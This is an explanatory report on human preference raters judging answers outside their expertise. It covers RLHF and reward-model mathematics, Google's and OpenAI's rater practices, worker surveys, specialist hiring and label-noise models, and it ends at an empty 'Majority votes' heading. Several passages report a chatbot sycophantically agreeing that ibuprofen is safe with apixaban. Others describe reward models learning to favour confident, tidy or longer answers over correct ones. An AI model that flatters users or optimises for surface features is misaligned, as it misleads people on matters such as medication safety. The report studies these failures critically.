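# Human preference data when raters judge answers outside their expertise, and the use of AI to process their notes

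## How human ratings are collected and what they are used for

Human preference data are records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. The companies behind large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pay people, called raters, to make these judgements, and use the judgements to train and evaluate the models. Generalist raters take prompts on any subject, while specialists take only prompts in a field they are qualified in. Some prompts go to raters who lack the knowledge to check the answers.

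Human preference data are important because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's question, collect preference data and fit a second model to them, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the second. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. When a computer can check the result, as with arithmetic or a program that has to pass tests, developers can train on that check instead. Medical questions fit neither case well. A dose is right or wrong, but no program can check a free-form answer about it the way it checks a sum, so a person often has to check it.

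### From prompt to stored label

Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and their collection methods. The most detailed public account is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons and the full instructions to raters. They took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five raters then independently compared each pair of answers.

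This section follows one rating of answers to a made-up cardiology question. The user's mother is 82, weighs 55 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. She is about to start apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The user asks what dose is normal and whether she can keep taking ibuprofen for her knees. A rater with no medical training compares two answers, A and B. Answer B is medically better because the standard dose halves for a patient who is at least 80 and weighs 60 kg or less, and taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding.

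| | Answer A | Answer B | Can this rater judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Headings and a short list | One dense paragraph | Yes |
| Clarity | Easy to follow | Takes effort | Yes |
| Tone | Warm and confident | Flat and cautious | Yes |
| Question addressed | Both parts | Both parts | Yes |
| Dose | 5 mg twice a day, too high for her | 2.5 mg twice a day | No |
| Contraindication (a reason a drug is unsafe for this patient) | Allows ibuprofen with food | Warns against ibuprofen | No |
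| Omission | Nothing about stopping the drug | Warns that stopping suddenly can bring on a stroke | No |

The rater can see that the answers disagree about the dose but not which one is right. A search might settle it, and Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web but banned chatbots. The omission is harder to judge, because the rater can see that B contains an extra warning but cannot tell whether it is vital or padding. If both answers had left it out, the rater would have seen no sign that it was missing.

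NVIDIA told its raters to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Other projects, including Google's, have had raters score the parts they understand and add a note.

Raters first score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but raters can reject both answers as invalid. The instructions rank correctness above clarity, so raters working outside their expertise have to start with the quality they cannot assess. If the answers seem tied, raters should lean slightly towards the shorter one. When a rater cannot tell which details matter, this rule slightly disfavors an answer that is longer because it includes an extra warning.

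The rater then writes a free-text note giving reasons for a score or, in some projects, admitting that they lack the knowledge to judge. Wang and colleagues asked for notes of 10 to 50 words that opened with a set phrase about which answer was better and by how much. They also told raters to avoid first-person statements, which excludes a note such as "I don't know enough medicine to check the dose." Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of all notes and in 62.4% of those for science and technology prompts. These figures measure how often raters wrote about correctness and don't show what they had checked.

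Projects usually use raters' notes only for quality control. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, 16 raters compared long research reports and gave their reasons in one to three sentences, which the project used for auditing but not for training.

Wang and colleagues then merged the scores for each comparison by keeping the three that agreed most, averaging them and rounding to a whole number. They discarded any comparison in which a rater had called both answers invalid, or in which even the closest three scores were more than two points apart. For example, three generalists rating the cardiology question might like the tidy answer and score −2, −2 and −1, while a fourth rater, a pharmacist, scores 3. The procedure would drop the pharmacist's score as an outlier, average the rest to −1.67 and round to −2, recording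 Answer A as better.

That example is invented, and discarding outliers presumably removes far more careless mistakes than expert judgments, but the rule can't distinguish between them. Discarding outliers also inflates the agreement figures, which can already be high when raters share a blind spot. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (where 1 is perfect agreement), which they attribute partly to the filtering, along with recruitment and quality control.

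Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts merging ratings into a single verdict with storing a share, such as the percentage of raters who preferred answer A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) stores the share, and in one of its datasets two crowdworkers and two domain experts judge every item. The share shows that raters disagreed but not who chose which answer. If both crowdworkers pick A and both experts pick B, the share is 50%, the same as when raters split evenly over a matter of taste.

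The final stored record is small. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. According to Lambert, projects that collect finer judgements, on five-point or eight-point scales, mostly reduce them to this form before training. He also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", because the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong. For the cardiology question, the record now lists A as the preferred answer and leaves out the pharmacist and any doubts people had.

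### How a reward model learns from the labels

A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to predict which answer raters would prefer. Developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small final layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward. The standard way to connect those numbers to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

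Here $P$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If $r_A$ is 1.5 and $r_B$ is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and no particular reward value means that an answer is correct.

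Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices in the data. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the raters' choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the raters chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and each adjustment changes the rewards to reduce this penalty. Because A is recorded as the preferred answer, fitting raises A's reward and lowers B's. It also raises the reward for features that A shares with other preferred answers, perhaps its headings or confident tone. Wang and colleagues used a variant that gives strong preferences more weight, and they left out ties.

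The last step trains the language model that users will talk to. Wang and colleagues had the model write four answers to each prompt, scored them all with the reward model, and shifted the language model towards answers that scored above the average of the other three. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model takes the place of human raters at this stage. Training raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by another AI model, from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10, but a model can improve that much and still get doses wrong.

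### Training a model and measuring it

Ratings can also be used to evaluate models without training them. A company can show raters answers from two models and count how often they prefer each model's answers. Lambert notes that the same kind of interface serves both training and evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material, and the company's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions human evaluations during and after training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers both uses.

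Bad ratings used for training change the model. The reward model generalises from its labels, so if it learns from cardiology ratings to score confident answers higher, that can affect answers on tax law, including answers no rater saw. Bad ratings used for measurement leave the model unchanged but mislead the company about it. The company may release the worse of two versions, or conclude that medical answers have improved when only their layout has.

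Using the same kind of rater for both training and evaluation is worse than using them for only one. A model trained to produce answers that generalists prefer will score well when generalists grade it, so the evaluation makes the training look successful instead of exposing its flaws.

### Why a rating goes wrong

Suppose a rater prefers Answer A, which gives the wrong drug dose in its second half. A conscientious generalist might do so after reading both answers closely, because they do not know the correct dose. A cardiologist who knows the dose might do so after three minutes, before reaching the second half. A third rater might click without reading, and a fourth might paste in a chatbot's verdict, against the rules, to finish sooner. The stored label is the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More time would help the cardiologist, but it would help the generalist only if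 a web search turned up the correct dose. Attention checks, which are simple items that anyone who is reading will pass, catch the rater who clicks without reading but not the generalist.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* imposed a fixed reading order because raters tended to decide after skimming the opening paragraphs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised answers, discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of why raters disagree, cites evidence that some raters tire, make minimal effort or pick labels to maximise their pay. It also cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

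Disagreement between raters doesn't reliably show which cause is at work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read, found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more with other raters. That is mildly reassuring about haste, but two raters who both skip the last paragraph of an answer may agree because they both missed an error there.

Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ, without either being wrong. If two answers had the same correct medical content, one rater could prefer the warm one and another the terse one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, but not when it comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Under Coyne's distinction, the rater's expertise matters when a rating is used as evidence about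 a fact, while a representative group of raters matters more when it is used as evidence about what people like. The cardiology label is a problem because a single judgement is used as both kinds of evidence.

Some raters have no view on the answers they compare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that people give only because someone asked. A generalist who must choose between two answers that give different doses, on a scale with no neutral option, is in much the same position. Repeating the question can expose some non-attitudes. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, though the sample was small and the questions concerned personal preference. Repeating the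 question would not catch a generalist who always prefers the tidier answer, because that person would make the same choice again. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who consistently misunderstand what "helpful" means.

### Random and systematic error

The direction of rating errors affects the final model more than their cause. Random errors are as likely to favour one kind of answer as another, while systematic errors favour the same kind across raters, such as confident answers. Adding raters helps with random errors. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes on the same prompts, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one rater, but their unanimous votes look like strong evidence.

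Suppose one model gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons, but raters cannot judge three comparisons in ten. If they guess on those, the better model's win rate drops to 57%, and it still wins. If they always choose the other model's answer on those because it has nicer formatting, the win rate drops to 42% and the company picks the wrong model.

Reward models show a similar preference for longer answers. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error. The reward model trained on their English-language data scored the sound answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the faulty one was longer. The accuracy of the model trained on their multilingual data fell by only 6.4 percentage points on the same test. The English result does not prove that the raters were misled by length, since thorough answers often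 are better and a reward model can overlearn a reasonable preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They interpreted this as a sign that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. Random clicking could explain part of the shift, because it pulls every average towards the middle of the scale. The study also concerns judgements of harm, which are very different from judgements of dosage.

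Lack of knowledge can produce random or systematic error. A generalist who can't tell whether a dose is correct may guess, which produces random error. If the generalist instead relies on the answer's headings and confident tone, the error is systematic, because every other generalist given the same task can rely on the same headings.

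## What companies, documents and raters have disclosed

### Google's instruction not to skip

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions for raters given prompts outside their expertise. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, and judged answers from Google's Gemini models on truthfulness and other qualities. Until that month, they could skip prompts far outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background skipping a niche cardiology question.

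Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new versions of the internal guidance, which TechCrunch had seen. Under the old version, raters skipped a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new one reads: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they had no knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms to evaluate. One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

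The contractor assumed that skipped tasks went to someone better qualified, but the old instruction, as Engadget quotes it, only told raters to skip. If Google had no specialists to take those tasks, the old rule left the prompts unrated. A company that evaluates its model only on prompts that generalists feel able to judge learns nothing about how it handles the others. That is a decent argument for the change, though Google didn't give it. NVIDIA made the opposite choice and told its raters to skip medical requests, which kept both uninformed and informed medical labels out of its data.

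Google spokesperson Shira McNamara told TechCrunch that raters "do not solely review answers for content" and also give valuable feedback on style, format and other factors. The statement, reproduced in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), adds that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems are working. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to score only the parts they understood, which might mean the formatting. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week for checking the accuracy of model answers.

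This reply answers much of the criticism. A generalist is qualified to score the two apixaban answers if they judge only layout and tone. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, Gemini can't learn a wrong dose from them, whereas it could from a reward model trained on them.

Because of the word "directly", Google's statement would still be true if the company used the ratings to decide which version of Gemini to release or which training method to keep, although either decision changes the model that people use. Aggregating ratings doesn't remove systematic error. FACTS Grounding checks whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs", meaning material that comes with the prompt. Someone who asks about their mother's blood thinner usually attaches no pharmacology text, so the benchmark doesn't cover that kind of question.

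Google has not published important details, including whether the rating form let raters leave the correctness score blank. If the form also asked for an overall score, a rater who honestly judged only the formatting still had to give a number that others would read as a rating of the whole answer.

It is also unclear what Google did with the notes. It may have sent tasks with notes to specialists, in which case the new rule was arguably better than the old one, because Google got a generalist's view of the format and an expert's view of the medicine. It may have kept the format scores and dropped the correctness scores, or given the whole rating less weight. Or nobody may have read the notes, in which case the rule just turned skipped tasks into guesses. The reports don't include the number of tasks with notes or Google's reason for changing the rule.

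The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists human-preference data among the training material. This doesn't contradict what Google said in 2024, because the card describes a later model and doesn't identify the raters.

### GlobalLogic's raters in 2025

Eidelson (2025) gave more detail about these raters in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. The article covered a complaint that the Alphabet Workers Union filed with the US labour board in February. The union said GlobalLogic had around 1,800 employees rating, labelling and training for Google's AI products. It alleged that the firm had banned talk of wages on its internal forums and had fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, for raising the subject. Google replied that it audits its suppliers and that the workers were Hitachi's employees.

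*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a fuller account that the magazine WIRED published in September 2025. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, recruiting people with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000. They rated, rewrote and tested answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* adds that the programme required a master's degree or a doctorate.

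An advanced degree doesn't make a rater a specialist in every subject they rate. A super rater with a master's in literature knows no more about apixaban than any other generalist, and neither account describes a system for matching prompts to raters' degrees.

GlobalLogic paid the super raters it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Generalist raters earned even less, although their tasks grew more complex, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that one generalist, Alex, complained of getting "more demanding" projects without a meaningful rise. Those projects may have been longer or fiddlier rather than outside her knowledge, but her complaint is consistent with an instruction that stopped generalists from passing on hard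 prompts.

In August 2025 more than 200 of the contractors lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic. The firm told one, Andrew Lauzon, that the reason was a "ramp-down on the project". Others believe that GlobalLogic was punishing them for protesting about pay and conditions, and two have complained to the labour board. Google again said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible as the employers. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

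WIRED had also seen internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system to rate answers automatically. Tom's Hardware notes that outsiders don't know whether the system was good enough to take over by the time of the layoffs, so the documents don't show that it replaced anyone. An AI rater trained on generalists' scores could learn their systematic errors and apply them to far more answers than people could read. The ratings could therefore have an indirect and possibly large effect on Google's algorithms, even if, as Google states, they don't affect them directly.

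### Five minutes a task

The best source on how raters spend their time is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by their union, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report, released on 30 September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), combines a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them.

One interviewee, who worked on Google projects through the GlobalLogic subcontractor Digitive, spent all day fact-checking, with five minutes for each task. Managers watched the times closely. Another Digitive worker recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling workers at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said she got almost no training but was expected to be 97% accurate, and that the written guides didn't cover the range of answers she and her colleagues had to rate. Another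 GlobalLogic rater had become good at judging factual accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it, until the firm moved her without warning to different tasks every day.

In a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had already described working at a frantic pace for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

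Five minutes is especially short for a rater who has to look things up. In the cardiology example, a rater could read both answers and still have time to search for the usual dose of apixaban. They would quickly find 5 mg twice a day, which is correct for most patients with atrial fibrillation and is the dose in Answer A. They would have to read on to the exceptions and compare them with the mother's age and weight to learn that this patient should get half that dose. A hurried check could therefore leave the rater more confident in the wrong answer than if they hadn't checked.

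Of the 160 people in the survey, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for their tasks. More than half of those, or at least a third of the whole sample, felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping was therefore still common across the industry in mid-2025, for reasons unrelated to expertise.

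AWU-CWA and TechEquity also give a striking headline figure, that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they are not adequately trained. The breakdown is less dramatic:

| How often respondents get tasks they are not adequately trained for | Share |
|---|---|
| Very often (several times a day) | 20% |
| Often (several times a week) | 26% |
| Sometimes (at least once a month) | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

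The 87% apparently includes everyone who did not answer "never". It would be fairer to say that 46% had the problem several times a week or more, which is still a lot. Training is also different from expertise. A pharmacist who was never properly introduced to the rating guidelines might still notice a wrong dose that a generalist with thorough training in them would miss.

The sample is also skewed. The researchers tested the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, on union members and then shared it through social media and workers' networks, between April and July 2025. In it, they told people that taking part was voluntary and that the results would support organisations trying to "build worker power". People with a grievance were presumably more willing to spend ten minutes on it. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, and their jobs included content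 moderation and checking search results, so only some compared chatbot answers. The percentages describe these 160 people and shouldn't be generalised to all raters.

The interviews are more useful here than the percentages because they show mechanisms that a survey would miss. A biologist with a doctorate said that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without degrees all did the same work, except on one task. A business expert who used to work on the freelance platform Outlier had a response marked down by a reviewer who knew nothing about the subject. Appeals took effort, so managers advised doing more tasks to bring the average back up. In a case like that, the company pays for expertise and then lets a non-expert overrule it, much as the outlier rule in NVIDIA's procedure could discard the one pharmacist's score.

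### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

In September 2026, two leaks gave a first detailed look at similar work for OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

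A generalist can judge some of this, such as a chatbot's claim to have had a nice weekend. Sycophancy is harder to judge, because agreeing with the user is only a fault when the user is wrong. If a user writes that ibuprofen must be safe to take with apixaban because pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and ChatGPT warmly agrees, a rater needs to know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding to recognise the reply as sycophantic and dangerous.

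Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the purpose as model evaluation, whereas Cox writes that contractors are training ChatGPT. Both may be right, since the same ratings can be used for either.

A week later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on a larger workforce. According to one internal document, projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox spoke to three of them, and all three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, must not use AI. The written ban for reviewers also covers the writing aid Grammarly, AI translation and automatic detectors, so reviewers have to look for telltale patterns themselves.

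Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One gave the number as "tons" in a group of thousands, which is an impression rather than a count. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two worked through Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

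The ban can make some labels worse. A generalist who secretly asked a current chatbot about the apixaban question would quite likely record a better label than one who obeyed the rules and guessed. But OpenAI would then mistake a model's judgement for a human's, and if it was using human ratings to find out where its models go wrong, the check would no longer be independent.

Cox also quotes a fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", though Cox does not identify OpenAI as one of them. This person either paid no attention and chose at random, or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

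The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. If 99 raters pick the better answer 70% of the time, one saboteur never does, and all 100 rate equally often, the overall rate falls from 70% to 69.3%. The damage is worse where a project collects only one rating for each comparison, because nobody outvotes the saboteur. Even then, the saboteur has to know which answer is better. Someone who knew no medicine and wanted to pick the worst apixaban answer would probably choose Answer B, the dense, gloomy paragraph, and record the right label by accident.

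### The hiring of specialists

The obvious remedy when generalists can't judge specialist answers is to hire specialists. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a company saying so. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 people, including a third of the team that labelled data for its chatbot Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*, which cites emails seen by Business Insider. Staff had just taken skills tests meant to determine their future roles. The layoff email, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), said "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 on one Friday, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The next day xAI promised to increase its specialist tutors tenfold, with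 openings in fields such as medicine and finance.

That is good evidence of what xAI wanted but weak evidence about ratings, because the company called its specialists hugely valuable without comparing their work with the generalists'. The plan may not have lasted. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, wrote in June that xAI had paused hiring for the specialist team, but the article comes from a minor investment site and the claim needs better confirmation.

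*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) about people who teach AI their own jobs, offers an explanation for the wider market. More than a year earlier, people in the industry had begun to worry that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on raters' scores had become very good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. The exception was programming, where a computer can check the result. For work such as financial analysis and advertising, AI companies set out to create their own tests, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what makes work in their field good.

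Specialists often do a different job from generalists, as well as knowing more. The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer who found work through Mercor. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria that an ideal answer has to meet. Each task took hours. People or models that lack an expert's knowledge can use such a list to apply it. If a cardiologist writes "halves the dose for a patient over 80 who weighs under 60 kg", a generalist can check Answer A against that in seconds.

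The client cancelled that project within days. Mercor, a platform that sells expertise, then offered Katya an evaluation job that took her back to generalist work. She scored chatbot conversations on things like tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. More recently, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year before, and said that its network contained more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If both headcounts are right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts work in a given week. Mercor also said that it spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on salaries. That suggests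 a good deal of automation at a company known for supplying people, but "salaries" may well exclude what it pays contractors.

The shift also shows in advertised pay. Surge AI is an older data company whose workers helped train ChatGPT. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, put Surge's advertised rate for experts in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour.

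| Raters | Hourly pay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers of all kinds, 2025 | $15 (median) | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Super raters at GlobalLogic's subcontractors, 2025 | $18–22 | Workers' accounts in Goreja |
| Super raters employed by GlobalLogic, 2025 | $28–32 | Workers' accounts in Goreja |
| Law, medicine and finance experts at Volga Partners, 2026 | $24 | Advertisements in AITraining.jobs |
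| Law, medicine and finance experts at Surge AI, 2026 | $300 | Advertisements in AITraining.jobs |

One of the two advertised rates for experts is 12.5 times the other, though both fall into the same category on the same day. Perhaps Surge wants senior surgeons and Volga Partners wants students, or the work is different. Either way, readers can learn very little about who did the rating from the word "expert" in a company's description of its data. The listings also don't show how many hours anyone gets, so the advertised rates can't be used to work out earnings.

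Such people are at least plentiful. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach models their jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Specialists have become a much bigger part of the business since 2024. I would be wary of concluding that generalists are disappearing, because Katya's second project shows the same companies still buying general judgements from whoever is available.

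### Why none of this measures the effect on a model

The text of the Google instruction is the strongest evidence in these accounts, because TechCrunch saw it and Google defended the new wording without disputing it. It shows what Google asked raters to do, but not whether they did it. A rater with five minutes and a quota may leave out the note or score correctness anyway.

Interviews can establish that something happens, and they are often the only way to learn of it, since no company would announce that a non-expert had overruled its business expert. But reporters and unions hear from people who want to talk, often anonymously and sometimes after losing their jobs, so even a dozen matching stories don't show how common something is. Raters also see only their own part of the work. Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never explained what the project was for,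 so she could describe her ratings in detail without knowing whether anyone trained a model on them.

The companies know how they use the ratings, so their statements are worth taking seriously, but the statements are short and were written in reply to bad publicity. Google's statement shows that the company has a use for generalists' ratings that doesn't depend on medical knowledge, but it doesn't give the share of ratings used that way.

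Leaks and interviews can't measure the damage. Someone would have to give a sample of the same prompts to specialists to find out how often the generalists were wrong and in which direction, then train or evaluate a model with and without the doubtful ratings. Comparing Gemini's medical answers from before and after December 2024 wouldn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because Google changed many other things about Gemini in the same period. For evaluation, at least, the raters' notes make part of the test easy. Google could exclude every rating that came with a note, recount the rest, and see whether the same version of Gemini still wins.

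## Mathematical models of a rater who cannot judge the answer

Nobody outside the companies knows how often generalists get specialist comparisons wrong. Researchers can still assume an error rate, or a reason for the errors, and work out the effects on the labels and on a language model trained on them.

### Flipped labels

The simplest assumption is that chance reverses a fixed share *e* of the labels, the noise rate. Let *p* be the probability that a rater who understood both answers would prefer answer A. The data then record a preference for A in two cases: the rater would have preferred A and the label survived, with probability (1 − *e*)*p*, or the rater would have preferred B and the label flipped, with probability *e*(1 − *p*). Adding them gives

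$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.3, the observed share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the right answer still comes out ahead:

$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *e* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, so noise shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. At one half, the labels contain no information about which answer is better. Above one half, most labels favour the worse answer, and collecting more of them increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

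A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Suppose informed raters prefer one chatbot's answers 60% of the time, and a company wants to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors. It needs about 96 clean labels. With *e* = 0.3, the 60% becomes 54%, and the company needs about 620. The lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, while the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². For *e* = 0.3 that is 1/0.16, or about six times as many.

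| Noise rate *e* | Observed share when *p* = 0.9 | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same dependence for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of language models they proved that the error after training is at most of order

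$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and *n* the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant as *e* rises means multiplying *n* by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². They get there by changing the training penalty. For each label they take 1 − *e* times the usual penalty, subtract *e* times the penalty that the opposite label would have produced, and divide by 1 − 2*e*. Averaged over random flips, this equals the penalty on clean labels.

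The correction needs a value for *e*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, argue that nobody can estimate a dataset's noise rate precisely, and they offer a version of the correction that still works when the developer's guess is too high. They cite a typical range of 20% to 40% for real preference data. At those rates, the formula requires about 3 to 25 times as many labels. Buying that many is expensive but may be feasible, and if all rating errors were random, it might be the sensible response to untrained raters.

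Wang, Liu and colleagues list lack of professional knowledge among the causes of noise, yet their formula applies one noise rate to every pair of answers. This is a strange assumption for a generalist, who can judge tone but not dosage. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model, in which a rater either judges a comparison carefully or tosses a coin. Tossing a coin on 60% of comparisons has the same effect as flipping 30% of the labels, since half of the guesses are right by luck. The paper gives lack of expertise as one example of why labels go bad, but a rater in its model can never do worse than chance.

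Random labelling errors distort a reward model when they are more common for some qualities than for others. Suppose informed raters would prefer a warm answer to a cold one 90% of the time, and a correct dose to a wrong one 90% of the time. Suppose also that generalists flip 5% of the labels on pairs that differ only in tone and 45% on pairs that differ only in dose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, clean data would give both qualities a reward of 2.2, but the noisy data give warmth 1.8 and the correct dose 0.16. A reward model that adds the two will score a warm answer with the wrong dose well above a cold answer with the right one, even though no rater was biased towards the wrong dose.

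An average noise rate can also hide pairs on which most labels are wrong. A dataset with *e* = 0.3 might have that rate on every pair, or it might have a rate of 20% on five-sixths of the pairs and 80% on the rest. In the second case, a reward model will learn the wrong preference on one pair in six, no matter how many labels the company buys.

### Majority votes

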